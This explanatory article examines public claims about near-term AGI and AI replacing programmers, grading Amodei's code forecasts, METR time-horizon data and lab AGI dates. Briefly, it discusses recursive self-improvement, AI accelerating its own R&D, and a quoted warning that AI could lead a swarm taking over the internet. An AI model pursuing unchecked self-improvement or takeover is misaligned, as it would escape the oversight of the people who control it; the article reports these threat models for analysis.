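# Hype and skepticism in public claims about near-term AGI and the end of software development

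## What is being claimed, and by whom

Generative AI systems, which produce text and computer code from written instructions, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Programming was one of the first kinds of paid work they changed. Code is text, the internet has plenty of it for models to learn from, and a computer can check much of it by running it. By 2025 the heads of large technology companies were citing the share of their firms' code that AI wrote. People at the companies that train the most capable models, usually called labs, were predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, would arrive within a few years. Many programmers, academics and journalists replied that the tools were far weaker than advertised.

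Much of the quarrel comes from treating four claims as one:

1. AI writes most code.
2. AI does most of what software engineers do.
3. Software jobs disappear.
4. AGI arrives within a few years.

The claim about code is already true at some large companies. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Other companies use different measures. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2025 that AI generated 20 to 30 percent of the code in some projects, while Meta set targets for the share of code changes in which an agent assisted, as Jacobs reported in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Nobody has a comparable number for the whole industry. The closest figure in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated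 75% of Its New Code* (2026) comes from a survey by the company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42 percent of their code in 2025.

### An engineer's week

In *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), Laurie Voss, writing as Seldo, divides software development into writing code, reviewing it, maintaining it, deploying it, scaling it, deciding what to build, deciding what counts as good, and making the result pleasant to use. Voss thinks AI has so far collapsed the cost only of writing code.

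Suppose an engineer's forty-hour week consists of 12 hours writing new code, 8 reviewing colleagues' code, 8 tracking down bugs, 4 releasing software and watching it run, and 8 working out with customers and managers what to build and whether the last thing was any good. (These hours are invented, and real weeks vary a lot.) If AI wrote all the new code, the rest would take 28 hours, so the engineer could do 40/28, or about 1.4 times, as much as before. The real gain would be smaller, because somebody has to read what the AI wrote. In *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that an engineer should review every line. If the extra reading takes 4 hours, the gain falls to 40/32, or 1.25 times. Writing new code is less than a third of this engineer's job, and the independent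 programmer Simon Willison made a similar point to NPR: "Our job is not to type code into a computer."

If AI also takes over the reviewing, the bugs and the releases, as Voss expects, it will have taken over 32 of the engineer's 40 hours of work, and one person can produce what five produced before. Four of the five then lose their jobs if people want no more software at the new price than they do today, but all five stay, in very different jobs, if people want five times as much. Voss assumes that demand is practically unlimited, citing the terrible websites of dentists and schools, but admits that this is speculative. Employers can also cut staff because of a forecast, before AI can do the work, so job losses are poor evidence that it can.

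The end of programming as a job would not amount to AGI. AI developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and works best where a computer can check success, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that choosing a new research direction is not that kind of task. Enthusiasts link programming to AGI through recursive self-improvement. They argue that labs run on software and research, so an AI that could do a lab's work could build a better AI, which would do the work better still. This argument holds only if skill at checkable tasks carries over into research judgment, or if research judgment matters less than people think, and most of the serious disagreement is about whether either is true.

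### Coding agents and the time horizon

A chatbot returns a block of code and stops. A coding agent is a similar model inside a program that lets it read a project's files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and keep trying with little human input. Colton Voege, a software engineer, told NPR that agents can get stuck in "death spirals" of testing without fixing anything.

The best-known measure of such agents comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task several times. Its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

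p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the predicted chance is exactly one half.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the history. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest reading, which it credits to The Information, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

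| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about a working week |

The pace has surprised people who work with the measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalled a January forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra, who was then at METR, thought that much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. A horizon of a working week is well above the January forecast and well below the March one, with a few weeks of the year left.

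The recent estimates are imprecise, though. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved many of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could help set an upper limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

People often misread the time horizon. It measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also rejects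 the claim that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, not someone who knows the project. The tasks come from a few technical fields and are cleaner than real work, which involves other people and has no automatic score.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent success is a low bar when these systems' main problem is reliability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. These are good reasons to doubt the exact hour figures and not to treat the chart as a measure of general intelligence, but they give less reason to doubt the trend. METR finds nearly the same growth at 80 percent success as at 50, though from a lower level, and a skewed sample of testers would have to become more skewed every few months to produce a curve this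 steep.

### What agents can do in December 2026

Agents now often finish well-specified programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can complete far larger projects when the specification is exact. In March, Cotra could already cite agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) and ported a big game. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months, and none of the results was flawless.

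AI agents do worse on the daily work of a lab. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23 percent in March. The share rose from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

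Ramez Naam makes the skeptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam calculates, agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while benchmark trends would suggest tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, and messier work probably explains some of that. Naam also extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general capability index rather than measuring them directly. Still, anyone who takes "a working week" to describe ordinary office work is greatly overestimating agents.

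Models are weakest at judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. People still direct the research at Anthropic, but after eleven weeks inside the company, METR concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

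### What counts as AGI

A predicted date for AGI means little without a definition. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defines it as AI that can replace most workers, "or at least most remote workers".

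Those are three different thresholds. AI might first beat people at most tasks, taken one at a time, but often fail to detect that it is solving the wrong problem. That would meet the definition of AGI that counts tasks, but hardly any remote workers would be replaceable, because nearly every job requires some ability to detect such mistakes. If AI gained this ability a few years later, most remote workers would become replaceable. Nurses, cooks and electricians would not, so AGI in the sense of replacing most workers would have to wait for good robots. Three forecasters using these different definitions could agree about every one of these events and still give dates for AGI many years apart.

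OpenAI has set itself narrower targets. It promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6 it announced that it had met the intern target, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The intern target is easier to check than AGI, but so far OpenAI has done the checking itself.

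### The speakers and what they stand to gain

Company heads make the most quoted claims. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Anthropic sells a coding agent and has recently gone public. Belief in fast progress brings such companies customers, recruits and capital, but self-interest doesn't explain everything they say. Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed. In a September post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement. A slowdown would cost these firms money, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as salesmanship, although warning that a product is powerful also advertises it.

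Employees of AI labs see models months before the public does, but they often own shares in their companies, and their judgments are not reliable. Anthropic staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

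Founders and investors need the boom to continue. Voege, whose startup had backing from the incubator Y Combinator, looked at the incubator's list of wanted companies in 2025 and found "just AI, AI, AI". The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. METR takes no money from the labs, but it accepts free computing credits and depends on the labs for access. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

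Working programmers might play AI down because their pay and craft are at stake, but their employers push them the other way. The same person can therefore be enthusiastic about AI at work and scornful of it online. An Amazon engineer told NPR that management pressured staff to use AI even where it served no purpose, and others said they tried to please their bosses by making up work that seemed to use AI. Amazon says it doesn't mandate AI use.

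Academic critics have a smaller commercial stake in their claims, but they do have past positions to defend. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the most persistent skeptics, credits recent gains partly to symbolic tools such as code interpreters, and says this vindicates the "neurosymbolic" approach. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is more restrained, welcomed METR's open-ended tests and was unsurprised that models fell short on them.

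Journalists and newsletter writers report these claims to the public, and they depend on attention or subscriptions for their income. Zvi Mowshowitz and Naam, who both ask readers to subscribe, drew different conclusions from much of the same evidence. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, was on the alarmed side. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he read METR's report on Anthropic as a sign that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Two weeks later, Naam concluded that the famous forecasts were badly wrong.

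### How to judge a claim

A speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't show whether it is true. Checking it requires the speaker's full statement, including whose code it covers, what standard it sets for AGI and what date it gives. It also requires finding out what anyone measured, what other people repeated and what happened afterwards.

Pichai said that AI generates 75 percent of new code at Google, which engineers then approve. The shortened version, "AI writes 75 percent of code", is a claim about the whole industry, where nobody has measured the share. Naam's 16 minutes is an adjusted figure for the length of research tasks at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time at one company. It doesn't mean that "AI can only do 16-minute tasks", because in the same data agents finished nearly half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

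## The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Dario Amodei's forecast about code is unusually easy to check because it had a number and a deadline, and Anthropic later published a figure to compare it with. Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, after its president, Michael Froman, asked whether AI would let people do more or leave them all idle on a basic income.

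Amodei answered with the example of programming, where he thought AI was moving fastest. According to the official transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected that "in three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" in which AI wrote "essentially all of the code". He immediately added that programmers would still have to specify what the app was for, settle the overall design, fit the code to other people's and judge whether the design was secure. While that remained true, he expected AI to make them more productive. But he thought that eventually "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", and that the same would happen in every other industry.

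Amodei used "I think" for the claim that AI would write 90 percent of code, "may" for the rest of the code, and only "eventually" for the rest of a developer's job. He didn't say whose code he meant, which caused most of the later dispute over the forecast.

Press coverage repeated the numbers but left out much of the rest of the forecast. Business Insider led with the hedged half, reporting that "AI, and not software developers, could be writing all of the code" in a year (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder*, 2026). *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) appeared in Fortune three days after the event, with a summary that forecast AI doing "all new coding and programming" within months. The caption under Amodei's photograph has "will" where he said "may". The body of the article is much more accurate, quoting the "may" and explaining that programmers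 would still set the goals.

Fore also reported that Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, disagreed with Amodei the day after the Council event and thought AI's share of code would be "more like 20-30%". Google's share was already above 25 percent at the time.

### The deadline passes

The forecast's six-month period, counted from 10 March, ended on 10 September. About a week earlier, The Information published a column called *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Its writers, Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, whether the forecast had come true. Claude's answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)" and called the forecast "wildly off the mark". Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production.

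A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, gave the columnists a more useful answer. He would not have been surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 percent of frontend code, which runs the part of a website that users see and click on, but his estimate for the infrastructure behind it was much lower.

Amodei returned to the forecast later in September. He said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people had thought the forecast falsified "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". The Information's column was about the share of code and didn't mention layoffs, so he was answering an objection it had not made. He also narrowed "the code" to Anthropic's code, and the low end of his range was well short of 90 percent.

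In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several articles relied on the first answer.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then checked the claim using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* puts the AI-written share of merged lines, those accepted into a shared codebase, at roughly 50 percent across the company. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if one also counted scripts that were run once and thrown away. Greenblatt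 thought that most people who hear "90 percent of the code" don't have throwaway scripts in mind, which seems right.

Greenblatt therefore judged that the forecast had failed even if it was read charitably, as being only about Anthropic. He didn't blame the journalists, because Amodei had made a flat claim and softened it without clearly withdrawing it. He did defend Amodei against people who kept quoting the twelve-month forecast without its "may". The bold forecast bothered Greenblatt less than the failure to admit that it had missed. Anthropic asks the public to trust its reports on how capable and dangerous its models are, and Amodei had an obvious incentive to look right.

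### "100 percent"

By January 2026 the claimed share of code written by AI had risen again, to 100 percent. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) one day and 27 the day before. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote, "100%, I don't write code anymore."

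There's no reason to doubt either of them about their own work, but Cherny also said that the figure across Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 percent, and the figure for Claude Code itself at about 90 percent. As the head of Claude Code, Cherny is a very atypical user of it. Amodei had given the same 70 to 90 percent range four months earlier, when Greenblatt's estimate was 50 percent of merged code.

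Amodei had meanwhile made a much larger forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January. He said engineers at Anthropic had told him that they let the model write the code and then edited it. "I don't know", he said, "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". These quotations come from the Forum's transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software. The forecast went beyond writing code to include the design work that he had reserved for programmers in March 2025. He made it as part of an argument about how soon AI might speed up its own development, and added that chip manufacturing and training time would slow that process.

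The headlines distorted Amodei's claim more this time. *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months* (Haider, 2026), published the next morning, changed "might" to "will" and doing most of engineers' work to replacing them. The headline also quotes "I Don't Write Any Code Anymore" as if Amodei were talking about himself. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers in 6 to 12 Months* (Small, 2026) kept "could" in the headline but opened by suggesting that software engineers "may soon be an extinct species".

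On a podcast in February, Cherny said that by the end of the year everyone would be a product manager and everyone would code, and that the title of software engineer was "going to start to go away", with "builder" replacing it. Futurism (2026) also quotes his caveats that people could not yet be "totally hands-off" with Claude Code and that somebody had to make sure its output was correct and safe. Munis (2026), *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, ran under the headline "Software engineers could go extinct this year", although Cherny had been talking about a job title starting to disappear.

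### Grading the forecasts

Anthropic finally gave a figure with a definition in *When AI builds itself*. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged. A footnote explains that the company's leaders had been saying 90 percent or more because they were including scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had drawn the same distinction seven months earlier.

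| When | Who gave the figure | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | low single digits | merged code |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | not stated |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90%, "on many teams" | not stated |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | about 50% | merged lines |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | not stated |
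| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70 to 90% | not stated |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | more than 80% | lines merged to production |

The figures for merged code are the best ones to compare, and together they show a plausible rise. A straight line from the low single digits in February 2025 to 80 percent in May 2026 passes through the mid-forties in October 2025. That is close to Greenblatt's 50 percent and suggests that Amodei's "absolutely true" was wrong.

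For Anthropic alone, the forecast of 90 percent missed its deadline badly but was close to true the following spring, and may have been fully true by then. Anthropic calls its figure of 80 percent conservative because its method fails to credit Claude with some lines, and because automatic tools rather than people wrote some of the other lines in the remainder. On the company's own strict count, what Amodei expected within six months took at least fourteen months. Amodei used "may" in the twelve-month part of the forecast, so that part can't strictly be wrong, but AI was not writing essentially all of the merged code in March 2026.

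The forecast was wrong if it meant all code. Google, which has its own frontier models and strong reasons to use them, had reached only 50 percent by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Microsoft and Salesforce had reported about 30 percent. Nolan also cites a study in *Science* that estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions American programmers put on the code-hosting site GitHub.

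Whether the forecast has since come true for all code depends on whether one counts code that nobody would have written by hand. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, had put Amodei's forecast in his calendar a year ahead, expecting to laugh at it. When the date came in March 2026, he found it less laughable than he had expected. He reasoned that people were perhaps writing as many lines as before, while AI was producing ten times as many in addition, for apps and libraries that would not otherwise exist.

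Figures that Anthropic gives for GitHub allow a rough test of this idea. Users made about one billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025, which is some 19 million a week. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week. If people were still making commits by hand at the 2025 rate and AI agents made the rest, the agents' share would be 256/275, or 93 percent. But commits vary enormously in size, and many of the new ones are surely experiments that nobody will use. So it's quite plausible that AI now generates 90 percent of the world's new code by volume, but there is no good evidence that it generates that share of the code businesses depend on.

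The skeptics of autumn 2025 were right that the forecast missed its deadline, but "wildly off the mark" now looks too harsh. Within eight months of that failing grade, AI was writing 75 percent of new code at Google and more than 80 percent of merged code at Anthropic. Someone who concluded from The Information's column that AI would not be writing most code any time soon would have been further off than someone who believed Amodei and added a year. Krishna's figure of 20 to 30 percent fairly described many companies in 2025 but was too low as a forecast.

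Greenblatt made the best estimate. In October 2025, he estimated that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. He could estimate this partly because he had asked what people were counting.

Cherny's forecast about job titles is hard to grade, since a few companies renaming a few teams would satisfy "start to go away". The Fortune headline is easier to grade, because software engineers have not gone extinct with under four weeks of the year left, though how their numbers have changed is a separate question.

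### Why share of code is a poor measure

Greenblatt guessed that even if Anthropic's leaders were right in September 2025 that AI was writing 90 percent of the code, the company's engineers would have been working less than twice as fast. Part of his reasoning was that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of very little value. A commenter on his post objected that merged code has to meet a standard, so a 90 percent share should make engineers at least four times as fast unless quality had collapsed.

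The arithmetic favours Greenblatt, at least for the share taken by itself. The engineer in the example of the previous section spent 30 percent of the week writing new code. If AI speeds up that part of the job by a factor s and leaves everything else alone, the engineer's total output rises by a factor of

S = 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If we generously assume that AI's code takes the engineer no time and that the engineer writes the rest at the old speed, then s is 2 when AI writes half the code, and output rises by a factor of 1.18. At 90 percent, s is 10 and the factor is 1.37. At 100 percent, the factor reaches its maximum of 1.43.

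So for this engineer, output would have risen by 18 percent if Greenblatt's figure of 50 percent was right, and by 37 percent if Amodei's 90 percent was. Going from 90 percent to the "100 percent" of Cherny and roon would raise output by a further 4 percent or so.

Anthropic reports much larger numbers. Its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as with no AI. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. It also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR's measurements have shown that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

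For a fourfold gain, the engineer with the 40-hour week would have to do all of the old work in 10 hours. Even if writing code took no time, that would save only 12 hours, and the other 28 would have to shrink to 10. AI would therefore have to be doing a lot of work that counts of code don't measure. It certainly does some work that produces very few lines of code. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, for example, Claude took about two hours to find the obscure debugging setting responsible, which would normally take two or three days.

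If everybody merges 8 times as much code, as the eightfold figure suggests, the engineer who used to spend 8 hours a week reading colleagues' code would need 64 hours at the old speed, which is more than a full working week. Either people now read much less carefully or AI reads for them. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks every proposed change. The company found in retrospect that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Anthropic also says that human review has become a new bottleneck. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes the same shift there, from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

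The share also can't show whether AI has replaced anybody's work. An engineer who merged one unit of code a day in 2024, nearly all of it typed by hand, might merge eight a day by 2026. If the engineer still typed as much as before and Claude added the other seven units, Claude's share would be 87.5 percent, which is close to what Anthropic reports. Anthropic's staff say they have mostly stopped typing code, and they are probably telling the truth, but the share alone can't confirm it.

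Some of the added code does work that people would have skipped. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic benefited from the fixes, but it didn't save four years of salary, because nobody would otherwise have made them.

AI's share of code also doesn't measure the code's quality. Although Anthropic's staff did not all agree, many thought Claude's code was somewhat worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If they are right, the AI code counted in October 2025 was of lower quality than the AI code counted in May 2026, and AI's contribution grew faster over those months than its share did.

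For two years, Sundar Pichai quoted the share of Google's code written by AI. He stopped in October 2026, saying that AI now touched nearly every line and the percentage no longer meant much. Instead, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he reported that Google's engineers submitted 30 percent more code changes and had to reverse about a third fewer in the four weeks after they got the company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Those are better measures, because a lot of bad code would increase reversals. But four weeks is a short time, and other things may have changed at Google during that period.

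### Most of the code, and no clear speedup

The best evidence that a high share of AI-written code can coexist with ordinary progress also comes from Google. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is taking over some components of the research while people remain involved.

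iXBT's Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code. It also reports that engineers handed 11.9 percent of pull requests over to an agent completely in September, up from 7.5 percent in April, while about 88 percent still needed a human. These figures show that the share of code AI writes is different from the share of work it does. An engineer who explains a change, lets the AI write all of it, spots a mistake and asks for another attempt has written none of the code but is still needed.

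DeepMind also tracks its models with an internal index built from 92 benchmarks. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, which is 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. The data cover only a few months since April and don't rule out a moderate speedup. DeepMind's overall judgment rested partly on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists.

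Google's leaders talked quite differently. In the same month Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to build the next Gemini. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that advances in self-improvement had made model development faster. He also said that human oversight would remain essential. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

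The difference may partly reflect real change, since Google released more Gemini 4 models after Argon. It also comes partly from vocabulary. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and DeepMind's safety report already acknowledges that AI does some of this. The two statements also served different purposes. The safety report rates the danger from AI-accelerated research as low for now, and a finding of rapid acceleration would have made that rating hard to defend. Kavukcuoglu was explaining to a financial newspaper how Google had caught up with its rivals. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements that could have shown the opposite, but its figures stop in September.

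### The post of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, a viral post said Anthropic's chief executive had said AI could replace software engineers in 6 to 12 months. Its wording exactly matches the headline of Small's article of 21 January. Amodei spoke of "six to 12 months" again on 12 September, but that was eight days after the post, so it can't have been the source. In that later remark, he warned that AI might by then be capable of leading a swarm that could take over the entire internet, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The post almost certainly repeated his Davos remark as worded in a headline that had already changed "most, maybe all" of the work to "replace".

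Amodei's window opened on 20 July 2026 and closes on 20 January 2027. Anyone who took the post for fresh news would have counted from September instead and arrived at March to September 2027. By September 2026, more than seven of the forecast's twelve months had passed, and it wasn't going well. Agents at DeepMind were completing about one change in eight without a human that month. For AI to do "most" of what software engineers do, end to end, progress would have to be very fast over the remaining six weeks. If that doesn't happen, people who believed the post will think Amodei has until September 2027, and skeptics who saw both versions may count his one forecast as two failures.

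## AGI dates given by people inside the labs

Amodei's forecasts about code and engineers are part of a larger forecast that AI will soon outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. Other company heads have given dates for the same thing, or for something they call by the same name, so the table lists what each of them said would arrive.

| Who | When | What would arrive | By when | In December 2026 |
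|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | human-level machine intelligence | 50% chance by 2028 | open |
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person | "probably next year, within two years" | missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | agents that "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | "may" happen in 2025 | mostly missed |
| Anthropic, citing Amodei | March 2025 | "powerful AI", equal to Nobel winners in most fields | late 2026 or early 2027 | open |
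| Musk | January 2026 | AGI | end of 2026 | about to miss |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | human-level performance on most professional tasks | February to August 2027 | open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | by early 2026 | AGI | about 50% by 2030 | open |

The 2026 forecasts by Musk and Suleyman and Hassabis's forecast come from a secondhand roundup, TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), so their exact wording is uncertain.

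Altman's best-known statement about AGI gives no date for it. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Nobody can check Altman's claim until OpenAI has built such a system.

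Altman's next sentence, about agents joining the workforce, gave a date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, counts it as a miss. That's a little harsh, because Altman said "may" and because by the end of 2025 an agent was writing all of Boris Cherny's code. But Altman also thought agents might "materially change the output of companies", and nobody has shown that they did so in 2025.

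Musk has the worst record. In 2024 he gave two dates for AGI, and both have passed. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted it "by year-end", provided that xAI could build enough infrastructure. AI has since solved a previously unsolved mathematical problem, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

Anthropic gave its date for powerful AI in a submission to the White House and defined the term in unusual detail. The system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any software a person can use, work on its own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment through digital connections. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted 12 times in his January 2026 essay.

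AI already meets parts of that definition. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. METR's latest time horizon is about a working week. The "most disciplines" part is harder to meet, because a computer can't check a new idea about a disease the way it can check a proof. Early 2027 will probably be too soon for AI to meet the full definition, though the date no longer looks absurd.

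Legg and Hassabis gave probabilities, so one outcome can't prove either of them wrong. Legg's forecast is remarkable mainly because he has kept it for fifteen years while most other people moved their dates towards it.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed forecast came from the AI Futures Project, the organisation of Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and put millions of dollars of his equity at risk by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, follows soon afterwards. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on it, explained its purpose to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. He said people heard Altman, Amodei and Musk promise AGI in three years, looked at the chatbots of the day and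 thought the promise was crazy, so the scenario was meant to show the steps from those chatbots to AGI. He also said that such forecasts usually end in total humiliation.

The title suggested more confidence in one year than the authors had. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028. Since then the group has revised its dates several times, using milestones narrower than AGI:

| Published | Milestone | Expected |
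|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 in the scenario |
| December 2025 | automated coder | May 2031 in the model; late 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | even odds before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 for all the authors |

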